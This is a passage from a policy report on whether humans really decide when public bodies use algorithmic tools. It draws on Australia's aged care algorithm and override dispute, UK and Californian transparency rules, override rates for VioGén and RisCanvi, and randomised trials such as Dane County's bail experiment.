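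This is a serious argument, and it resembles Green's point that discretion can favour some people over others. But an algorithm that underrates an illness will make the same error for every client who has it. The department's remedies also address only some kinds of mistake. If an assessor enters a wrong answer, the delegate can request a correction within 42 days. If every answer is right but the resulting level is still too low, there is nothing to correct. The assessor who met the client can do nothing, though the client can ask for a review within 28 days.

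An official told the hearing that the delegate checks how the assessor has filled in the tool, and that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm." This is barely a decision, because the rules then allow only one result. An assessor who is sure that a client needs more help may therefore be tempted to get it by altering the answers, which would leave false information in the record instead of an honest disagreement. No published evidence shows how often this happens.

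#### Complaints and what they can show

iTnews reports that some people asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened and came out with a lower level of support. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by mid-2026, and Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, describes requests as up nearly sixfold. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, collected more than 150 examples of results it considers wrong, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The providers' income depends on these funding levels, so they are not neutral. But the complaints also come from within. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at its use as a prescriptive algorithm, and the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate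 inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in it among the settings that too often hasten older people's decline.

The department changed the decision in 24 of the first 181 reviews it finalised, or 13%, but this doesn't establish the error rate among all clients. The true rate could be lower, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a problem. It could also be higher, because many people never ask, and a reviewer who has to apply the same criteria can't fix a fault in them.

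#### The Ombudsman's report

On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report that found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports his main findings that assessors had no authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate, and that public information did not adequately explain how the system turned answers into results. The department had cited its trials and more than 200,000 later assessments as evidence for the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

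Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint in the report, from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The case shows how a disputed result can harm a family. Anderson's finding is about how the department built, explained and supervised the system. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Orange City Life quotes his criticism that the department had failed, and perhaps still fails, to understand important parts of its own legal rules.

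Part of that confusion was about the override. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the rule the department relied on, section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, does not mention overriding assessments. The department answered that the section sets fixed criteria for each level and so leaves no room for a different one. The Ombudsman agreed that current law gives assessors no power to substitute their own decision. A rule can thus remove discretion without mentioning people or machines, and the senators who examine such rules may not notice.

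Anderson recommended legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. But he also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian story. This weakens the case for relying on either the assessors or the algorithm, because an unqualified assessor will make poor overrides and also give the algorithm poor answers.

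#### Where the law stands

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, as The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) records. The Greens co-sponsored it with the opposition Coalition and independent senator David Pocock. It would require assessment tools to "support, not replace" the judgement of approved assessors. According to Aged Care Insite, an assessor could overturn a result that understated a client's needs or priority. An override that mainly raises ratings would help people whom the tool underrates, but it would increase spending and leave ratings that are too high uncorrected.

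The governing Labor Party controls the lower house, where it moved to shut down debate on the bill. In August, Aged Care Insite described the bill as stalled. In November, a Senate committee issued an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. Labor's senators reserved their position, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

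The government has instead offered assessors an escalation route for referring doubtful results to the department. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of that year. Anderson doubted that referral would be enough. It could work for rare and complex cases, but it moves the judgement from somebody who has met the client to somebody who has not, and it creates another queue if many results are wrong.

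A compromise would let assessors move a client by one level if they give a written clinical reason, with a second clinician checking a random sample of the moves. The department could then see whether assessors in one region were raising levels far more often than those elsewhere. Nobody has tried this with the Integrated Assessment Tool since the change, so its effect on consistency is unknown.

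#### A power that the software left out

Another Australian system failed in the opposite way. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payments for missing required activities. Nobody updated the software to include that decision, so it kept cancelling payments automatically. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the error went undetected from April 2022 until September 2023, and that the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

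In aged care, the software kept an override button and a box for reasons after the rules no longer allowed overrides of home-support levels. In the job seekers' case, officials were allowed to override the result, but the software had no button for doing so. A council should therefore check that staff have both the authority and the button, by having someone take a test application through the live system and try to change its result at every stage.

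### Making it as easy to disagree as to agree

People who have the power to disagree with a tool may still avoid doing so because it takes more work. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) recommends cases for action against people who may have no right to stay. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about it, and the Guardian reported in November 2024 that officials have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but can accept one by clicking a button, without explanation. The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based tool for managing work and says that an official reviews every recommendation.

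Asking for reasons is sensible, since an override affects somebody's life and others should be able to check it. But asking only those who disagree with the tool discourages disagreement. Suppose the grants software did this too, and a written reason took five minutes. A panellist with three minutes per application would use up her time for that application and most of the next one each time she disagreed. By the end of a long evening, accepting the forecast would be the only way to finish. The Guardian's account does not establish how much this affects Home Office officials, but it is clear that the requirement pushes them towards accepting the tool's recommendation.

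The council could require panellists to write one sentence naming the fact that mattered most, whether they agree or disagree with the tool. Agreeing and disagreeing would then take roughly the same effort, although reasons for agreeing can soon become stock phrases. The council could instead ask for reasons on every override and on a random fifth of the acceptances, chosen after the panellist has decided. Panellists would then have to read each application knowing they might need to explain their decision. Both designs are reasoned guesses, and the council could compare them in an inexpensive trial.

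Managers can add pressure of their own. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed the Allegheny call screeners for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), and found that organisational pressures and incentives were among the factors that affected how much the screeners relied on the score. In November 2025, Australia's health department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides as part of managing their contracts, and promised a "supportive and educational approach". But the five-year contracts are worth A$1.5 billion, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO), and an organisation with a contract at stake may discourage even the overrides that the manual still allows.

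Monitoring overrides helps to find faults in the tool, but it discourages panellists from overriding if the figures are used in their appraisals. The council should therefore send the figures to whoever maintains the tool and not use them to decide who sits on next year's panel. It should not set a minimum or maximum number of overrides either, because pressure to make them compromises a panellist's independence as much as fear of making them.

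### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the people nearest to it can take the moral and legal blame, although they had little control over what happened, and the system's reputation survives. The title compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators acted on that belief and received much of the blame.

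The Australian delegate is in a similar position. She is the legal decision-maker, so the client gets angry with her first, but the people who wrote the algorithm and the rule determined the result. The Detroit police chief put his officers in the same position when he blamed them for a false facial-recognition match.

Accountability can make officials check a tool's output, provided that it covers what they can control. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. It is fair to hold a panellist accountable for reading the application and giving an honest reason, but not for a model trained on the wrong outcome.

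Fear of blame works like the extra penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. In the earlier example, that penalty caused the recommendation to determine a third of the panellist's decisions. Halving the penalty would reduce that share to a fifth. Without it, she would make every decision on her own judgement of the evidence, including whatever she had learned from the tool. Albright's explanation for the Kentucky results suggests that such a penalty exists in practice.

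Aviation offers one way to make it safer for people to report mistakes. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes in confidence to a programme run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The aim is to learn about errors that people would otherwise hide.

The council could adopt a modest version before the first meeting by promising in writing to defend any decision a panellist made honestly on the evidence she had, whether or not she followed the tool. When a funded project fails, the review would cover the forecast and the council's weights as well as the vote. If the panel backs the lunch club against the forecast and the cooker arrives two months late, the reviewers should ask what the panellists knew when they voted. They should ask the same about a festival the tool recommended that never took place.

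## Showing on screen, in the record and to the public who decided what

Before she votes, a panellist needs to be able to tell on her screen which words are the lunch club's and which are the tool's. The club will want an explanation soon after the vote. A year later, nobody will be able to say what the panellists knew unless the council kept a record of what they saw. One display can't meet all three needs, because a clear screen may leave no record for a reviewer and a full log doesn't help a club that never sees it.

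### What the panellist sees

Once a panellist has marked the application, the screen could show her this:

| Part of the screen | What it shows for the lunch club |
| --- | --- |
| From the application | "Our last project finished six months late because the hall flooded." (page 4) |
| From the tool | Chance of finishing on time: 45% to 75%. Against: last project finished late (page 4) |
| Not considered by the tool | The reason for the delay; a photograph of the budget, which it could not read |
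| From the panel | Decision, amount, conditions and reason: all empty |

Naming the source stops her from mistaking the tool's wording for the club's, but it probably won't make her sceptical. Participants in the Dutch experiments on teachers' contracts followed an algorithm's score about as readily as an expert's. The page number may help more, because people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it cited sources. Some British officials already have a tool that summarises barring referrals and links its citations to the source material, according to *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, the UK government's index of such tools.

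The wording of uncertainty also affects how people use a tool's answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that may have been due to chance. The experiment tested phrases, so it doesn't show how a panellist would react to a range of 45% to 75%.

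The decision field should start empty because people tend to keep an option already selected for them. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies of this effect and found that making an option the default raised its uptake by about two-thirds of a standard deviation on average. The effect varied a lot, so a grants panel might react more or less strongly. An empty field must also mean "undecided". If the software turns it into a refusal at the deadline, refusal becomes a default that the panel can't see.

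The case for listing the information the tool did not use is more speculative. The list ought to help a panellist find grounds for disagreeing, but she will soon stop reading it if it is a standard set of twenty limitations. The software should list only what is missing from the application in question. Even then the list will be incomplete, because the software can detect an unreadable photograph but not a phone call that nobody logged. The council should try the list with part of the panel before relying on it.

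Sometimes it is better to hide the tool's output. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possible fraud in requests for an advance on a first Universal Credit payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff receive flagged requests mixed with a control group. They see no risk rating and do not know that a model made the referral. This prevents them from deferring to the score, but also makes it harder for them to notice a pattern in the model's mistakes. Hiding the output suits a tool that only picks cases for checking, but not one that gathers evidence for the panel to use.

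### A completed record for the lunch club

For each application, the council could keep a record like this one:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Application | No. 217, Sunday lunch club, 4,800 for a new cooker |
| Authority and rules | Panel of nine residents, under the council's grant rules of 3 February |
| Tool and version | Grants tool 2.3, with the models and settings the council fixed on 20 February |
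| What the tool produced | A range of 45% to 75% for finishing on time; two points for and two against; no score or recommendation. Exact text attached |
| What it did not consider | Cause of the last delay; photograph of the budget |
| What panellists saw, and when | 4 March: panellists 2 and 5 read the full application and marked it 9 and 3, then saw the tool's output. 6 March: panellist 8, as third reader, did the same and marked it 8. 18 March: all nine saw the marks, the output and page 4 |
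| Changes of mind | Panellist 5 moved from 3 to 7 at the meeting, after hearing about the flood |
| Decision | 18 March, 20:40: pay 2,400, if a qualified fitter installs the cooker. Seven for, two against |
| Reasons, written before any draft letter | "Forty people eat there every Sunday. The flood explains the late finish. The club can raise the other half by June." |
| Departure from the tool | No recommendation to override. The panel gave little weight to the late finish, because of the flood |
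| Letter | The tool's first draft invited the club to reapply. A clerk rewrote it on 20 March. Both versions attached |
| Limits | Applies to this project only; not a judgement of the club's reliability |
| Challenge | The club may ask for a review by 17 April, by someone who did not vote |

If the tool had recommended "decline", the panel would have recorded that it departed from the recommendation and named the fact that justified the departure. The panel would also name a fact when it followed a recommendation, so that following it took as much effort as departing from it.

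In *Record Sufficiency*, independent researcher Brandes (2026) proposes a test for records like this. A reader with only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it may be relied on for, work through it again and challenge it. The line on limits shows what the decision may be relied on for, since without it somebody at next year's meeting might take "funded" to mean "reliable".

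The record must also be true. Brandes argues that the people who decide should make the record at the time, because a later reader can't tell an accurate late record from an excuse. US courts similarly judge a federal agency on the grounds it gave when it acted.

Software can check only some of this. Brandes planted one defect in each of 164 copies of three invented records. An automatic format check caught every copy that lacked a required field and none of the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. A false record can pass any check of this kind because the software has nothing outside the record to compare it with.

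In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about keeping records for accountability, and some reported that employees resisted it. Brandes recounts that most of those who noticed a change in their organisation thought it was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. The council should therefore have the software log times and versions where panellists and clerks can't edit them. It should not use reading times to rate panellists, or they will learn to leave pages open without reading them.

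### California's rule for police reports

Some police officers now use software that drafts a report from their body-camera recordings. A court may later read that report as the officer's own account, so California passed Senate Bill 524 to show how much of it came from the software. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*.

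Section 13663 of the California Penal Code now requires each police agency to have a policy under which every AI-assisted report names the program used and states that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part". The officer must sign the report to confirm that she has reviewed it and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. A draft does not count as the officer's statement.

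The first draft is the most useful of these. A defence lawyer who compares it with the signed report may find that the officer added a threat that was not in the draft, or left in a mistake that the recording contradicts. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and its director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California Senate press release that too often "police narratives become the default truth", even when they contain errors.

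An early version of the California law would have made agencies keep every draft, but the final law requires only the first. If an officer tells the software to rewrite a report, the first draft and the signed report will show that the words changed, but not whether the officer or the software changed them. The required sentence is also the same whether AI wrote one paragraph or all of them. Agencies don't have to record which version of the program they used or how long the officer spent reviewing the report.

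For the grants letters, the council can go further at little cost by keeping every draft and marking who wrote each change.

### The UK's public register and one grants tool in it

The public can't tell from the record of one case which tools an office uses. iTnews reports that an Australian regulator examined the websites of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so, and those four were unclear about how.

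The UK has a standard template for such disclosures. Its guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. Each entry has a short description for general readers and a longer part on the responsible official, the data, the risks and how people review the output. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, publication became mandatory for central government bodies in 2025, and 125 entries were public by the time the article appeared in 2026. Councils may publish entries but don't have to.

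Enforcement is light. Departments seeking approval for certain digital spending must explain how they meet the commitment, but answering "no" does not automatically lead to rejection, according to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025). *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) finds that information is easier to discover in the UK's register than in China's, but argues that transparency in practice depends on whether citizens, the media and civil society can use that information.

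Salix Finance helped to run a fund for making social housing more energy-efficient, and grant recipients had to send it an assessment of their fraud risks. Salix Finance's entry, *Fraud Risk Assessment Reviewer*, describes a Microsoft Copilot tool, built by the consultancy PwC, that compares each assessment with a checklist. The tool marks each item "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gives a reason and the supporting evidence. An analyst checks every output and may override it.

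This is more informative than "a person makes the final decision". A reader learns what the analyst sees, what she checks and that she can change the result. Salix Finance also published its forecast of 77 cases and the results of a small test. But several answers leave a reader unsure who decides:

- The tool had a "first time pass rate" of 88% in the test, against 91% for people. Salix Finance doesn't define the term. If it means the share of checklist items marked "satisfied", the tool and the people could have disagreed on as few as 3 items in 100 or as many as 21.
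- Salix Finance describes the results as repeatable, but the tool always uses the latest available version of GPT. A reviewer who ran an old case again might be using a different model, so only a stored output would show what the analyst saw.
- Analysts record their final judgement in "the firm's risk documentation". That seems to mean PwC's, which leaves it unclear whether the public body holds its own record of overrides.
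- Under appeals, Salix Finance answers "N/A" because the public does not interact with the tool. A landlord whose assessment fails the checklist has never touched the tool either, but may still want to challenge the result.

The entry doesn't include the number of overrides, which is understandable because Salix Finance published it in October 2025, about a month after the work was due to start. But the page lists no later update, although the project was due to end in April 2026.

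According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), the Eurocities standard, a template from a network of cities, requires a city to state whether its tool describes, diagnoses, predicts or prescribes, and how people can object. These categories roughly match the distinction between a report, a score and a recommendation.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A claimant refused sickness benefit needs to know what happened in her own case. For certain decisions based on high-risk tools, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives her a right to an explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (quoted in Brandes). The right applies when a caseworker decides with the tool's help, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR may not. It does not cover tools that Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts from the high-risk class, and these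 can include summarisers.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on case C-203/22, explains what the GDPR entitled her to know. Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

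A benefits claimant could be told, "Your score was 38. With a current hospital letter it would have been 52." This is useful if the office refuses every claim below 40. If a caseworker decides, it explains only the score, and the claimant also needs the caseworker's reasons. Otherwise she may get the hospital letter and then learn that the caseworker refused her for something else.

The lunch club's letter can cover both in four sentences: "Three residents read your full application. A tool estimated a 45% to 75% chance that you would finish on time, but it could not read your budget photograph. The panel awarded half the cost because it thinks you can raise the rest by June. If we have missed something, tell us by 17 April."

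### Secrecy, boilerplate and empty reassurance

Fraud investigators object that disclosure helps people cheat. The UK guidance accepts that somebody who knows too much about a fraud tool could change their behaviour to avoid it. The ICO, the UK's information regulator, let the Home Office withhold parts of its documents on IPIC, the immigration tool, under a law enforcement exemption.

An office can usually keep a model's details secret and still publish what its staff do. DWP withheld the design and training data of its advances model but explained how staff receive the requests it flags. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's separate fairness assessment, disclosed that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected flagged requests from the two groups at equivalent rates. DWP said it would retrain the model.

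A department can harm itself by keeping secret the role people play in its decisions. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that a campaign group obtained details of one DWP tool and concluded that the risk score did not appear to control what caseworkers decided. DWP could have published this reassuring information before it started using the tool.

DWP still doesn't publish how many requests its advances model flags, so the public can't tell how often staff agree with the model. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* If the model flagged 10,000 requests in that time, staff agreed with most of the flags, but if it flagged 100,000, they dismissed most of them. Fraudsters would learn little from the total about how to avoid being flagged.

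When a detail is too sensitive to publish, somebody independent can still examine it. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Governments could handle fraud tools in a similar way, but an office would still need to tell people that it used a tool. Privacy International complains in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* that migrants know too little about IPIC and another Home Office tool to challenge them.

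Another objection is that reasons turn into boilerplate. EU law requires online platforms that remove or restrict content to state their reasons, including why the content fell under the rule they applied. Brandes examined 25 of these statements from a public database, one from each of 25 platforms, and found that 18 had no free text explaining this, or 24 on a stricter reading. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked.

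The council can require each reason to include a fact that would be untrue of most other applicants, such as the flood. Software can flag sentences that recur word for word, although similar cases sometimes deserve the same reason. This check fails if a language model writes the reasons, because it can produce 340 differently worded refusals that all leave out the panel's actual reason. The panel therefore has to write its own reasons, and a reviewer should compare a sample of them with the applications.

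The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure can reassure people without informing them. In *Urgent Journal Messages*, its entry for a tool that flags urgent messages from benefit claimants, DWP states that an agent always determines the next steps. That may be true of all two million messages the tool handles each month, but the tool affects which of them the agent reads first. In its entry for the advances model, DWP states that people make all payment decisions, but it also mentions requests that are "approved automatically". People seem to decide only the requests that are flagged.

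Such statements can also reassure official readers. The IMA (2026), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, took some of its assurance about the advances model from DWP's own fairness assessment and from DWP having published an entry. By then the model had been in use for about four years, based on the start date in Counsel, but DWP had published the entry only in December 2025.

Even a false or vague public entry is worth having, because it gives journalists and claimants something to check. To make the entry informative, the council should add yearly figures for how many applications no resident read in full, how often the panel departed from the tool, and how many reviews changed the result. If the council writes that residents decide, but no resident read 250 of the 400 applications in full, readers can judge the claim against that figure.

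## Testing who is really deciding, before and after launch

A low override rate doesn't show whether caseworkers or the tool are making the decisions. Suppose the benefits office reports that its caseworkers overrode the tool's recommendation in 5% of sickness benefit claims last year. The caseworkers may be deferring to the tool, or they may be reading every claim and usually agreeing with the tool because its recommendations are good. The office needs other evidence to find out which is true.

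### Override rates in Poland, Catalonia and Spain

From 2014, Polish job centres used a score based on 24 pieces of data to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could reject the computer's result, but they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

In Catalonia, a tool called RisCanvi rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and the rating goes into reports that judges use when deciding on parole. A prison official told Pascual (*RisCanvi*, 2021) that staff change the rating in only 1% of cases.

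Spain's VioGén algorithm rates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further abuse. Police can change the rating, but officials said officers accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives the same figure from a 2014 study.

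| Tool | Staff changed the result in | Why staff may have deferred to it | Why the low rate may not mean deference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polish profiling | Just under 1% | Clerks lacked time and feared their supervisors | Clerks chose the answers that produced the score |
| RisCanvi | 1% | Approving the rating takes less thought than questioning it | People given the same 43 facts predict about as well |
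| VioGén | About 5% | Officers under pressure have little time to question it | Officers supply much of the information behind the rating |

Polish clerks could influence the result without overriding it. They had to match each person's account of the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 options, so a clerk who wanted someone in a particular group could choose the option that put that person there. The national rate also hid differences between offices. AlgorithmWatch found that the computer made the final decision in many areas, while in others its result was only part of a wider assessment.

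It is plausible that staff honestly agree with RisCanvi's ratings, because a researcher with access to the algorithm told Pascual that people given the same facts predict reoffending about as accurately as it does. But people and the algorithm could be equally accurate and still rate the same prisoners differently. Staff who keep a high rating may also still let the prisoner out, with shorter leave or an electronic tag. The 1% may be out of date too, as Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that the Catalan government would update the algorithm that year.

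Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from the 95% figure that an algorithm is making the decision. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, likewise considers human oversight of VioGén a formality. An Eticas text on the AI Incident Database provides some support for this, reporting that officers raise the risk level even less often when they feel overworked. Eticas acknowledges that its sample was unrepresentative.

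The Star's article, a New York Times report, also describes a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The tool had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These deaths show how serious the consequences of a wrong rating can be, but not whether officers working without VioGén would have rated the women differently. Spain reformed the system in 2025, and officers must now collect more information about each woman's circumstances, so the 95% figure may no longer apply.

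Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to judgement. They fall to zero if the rules remove the power to override, as Australia's rules did for home-support levels. They never include applications that a shortlist left out.

### Hiding the output for a random half of cases

A better test compares the decisions caseworkers make when they see the tool's recommendation with those they make when they don't. The tool produces a recommendation for each of 1,000 claims, but the software shows caseworkers only 500 of them, chosen at random, and stores the rest. Random selection makes the two groups of claims alike on average, so any difference in how often decisions match the recommendations comes from showing them or from chance.

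Suppose 400 of the 500 decisions match the tool when the output is hidden and 475 of 500 match when caseworkers can see it. The effect is 95% − 80%, or 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval allows for chance:

$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{500}+\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500}} \approx 0.15 \pm 0.04$$

The effect is therefore probably between 11 and 19 percentage points. Caseworkers would have disagreed with the tool on about 20% of claims if they hadn't seen its recommendation, and they disagreed three-quarters less often when they saw it.

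The 15-point difference is a lower bound on the share of decisions the output changed, because changes towards the recommendation and changes away from it cancel out. If the output moved 17% of decisions towards the recommendation and 2% away from it, the difference would be 15 points, although 19% had changed. The upper bound is 25%, because at these rates at least 75% of decisions would match the recommendation with or without the output.

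Another office could have the same override rate and a very different result:

| | First office | Second office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions that match when the output is shown | 95% | 95% |
| Decisions that match when it is hidden | 80% | 94% |
| Net effect | 15 points | 1 point |
| 95% interval | 11 to 19 points | −2 to 4 points |
| Share of decisions changed, at the observed rates | 15% to 25% | 1% to 11% |

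In the second office, the tool had almost no net effect. Its caseworkers would have agreed with the tool on nearly every claim anyway.

The comparison fails if caseworkers can look up the hidden recommendation. It also weakens if they learn what the tool tends to recommend from the claims where they see its output, and apply that knowledge to the other claims. An office with many caseworkers can reduce this problem by randomly choosing which of them see the output at all, but it then needs more claims because caseworkers differ.

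The grants council has to adapt the test because its tool gives evidence and makes no recommendation that a vote could match. The council should also compare marks rather than awards. Only 60 projects can win, so a project that benefits from the tool's evidence may take a place from one in the hidden half.

Panellists already mark each application before they see the tool's evidence, so the council can count how many marks they then change. But people sometimes change their minds on a second look without new information, so the council should ask panellists to reconsider a random half of the applications without the evidence. If they change 12% of marks after seeing the evidence and 5% after only a second look, the tool accounts for about 7 percentage points.

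### The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

Dane County ran such a test on real court hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest, a court official called a commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to set cash bail. The county was introducing the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the hearings.

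*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Decisions matched the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) when it was hidden and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) when it was shown. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 10.

So the recommendation had some influence, but the decision-maker still departed from it in a quarter of cases. With this much disagreement in both groups, the share of decisions that changed could be anywhere from about 6% to 55%.

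#### Measuring accuracy when some outcomes are invisible

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. When a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released on a signature bond. Random assignment lets researchers compare the number of mistakes in the two groups, even though they can't count all the mistakes in either one.

Imagine 500 hearings in each group. Without the tool, 100 people get cash bail, and 80 of those on signature bonds are arrested again. With the tool, 120 get cash bail and 72 of those on signature bonds are arrested again. The groups are alike, so about the same number of people in each would be arrested again if everyone got a signature bond. The 8 missing rearrests must therefore be among the people who got cash bail. Of the 20 extra people who got cash bail, 8 would have been arrested again and 12 would not.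 The tool prevented 8 mistakes and caused 12, so it added 4. In general,

$$\Delta\,\text{mistakes} = \Delta\,\text{cash bail} + 2\,\Delta\,\text{rearrested on signature bonds} = 20 + 2(-8) = 4$$

This counts both kinds of mistake equally. It also assumes that the tool affects rearrests only through the decision, which would be false if a commissioner warned people about their scores.

In the real data, showing judges the recommendation made no significant difference to accuracy. Following the recommendation in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to a judge, mainly because more people who did not need cash bail would have had it imposed on them. In the version they published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that replacing the judge with a large language model reduced accuracy, though newer models might do better.

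The grants council could use the same calculation when deciding whether to hold back half of a club's money. The council never learns whether a club that received half would have finished on time if paid in full.

#### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports on the trial after two years of follow-up. The tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations, though the effect was larger than average in some groups. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner had the tool's output, compared with 58% without it.

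But the tool did not significantly change crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. About 28% of people in the group with the tool were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the group without it. Griffin and colleagues' best guesses are that the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well, and that bail itself probably changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If bail had so little effect, even perfect predictions could not have helped much. An office should check whether its decisions affect the outcome it cares about before it buys a tool to improve them.

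An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on decisions but some signs that the tool made them more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. These effects partly cancel out in an average, so an office should also compare results for different groups, with enough cases in each to tell real differences from chance.

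In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would assess all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final findings came out.

The Dane County results fit the wider evidence on courts. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kentucky's recommendation had a larger effect on first bail decisions, so an office can't assume its own tool will have little influence.

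### Influence that improves decisions

A tool can influence a decision without taking it over. Good information should change some decisions, and a tool that changed none would be a waste of money.

In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, child protection supervisors received a risk score with the usual records. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) evaluated the score in a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals. The score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others, and it reduced later reports of maltreatment. The supervisors still made the decisions, and the score appears to have helped them focus on the right children.

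A tool can also influence decisions without making people agree with it more. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of social workers in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children. For randomly selected families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 based mainly on the family's history with child protection services.

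The teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate children with high scores more often. But a combined index of later hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell slightly (p = 0.046), and later hospital visits for injuries fell by 21% (p = 0.07). The discussion notes suggest that the score saved workers from searching through the family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. A test that measured only agreement with the score would have found almost no effect.

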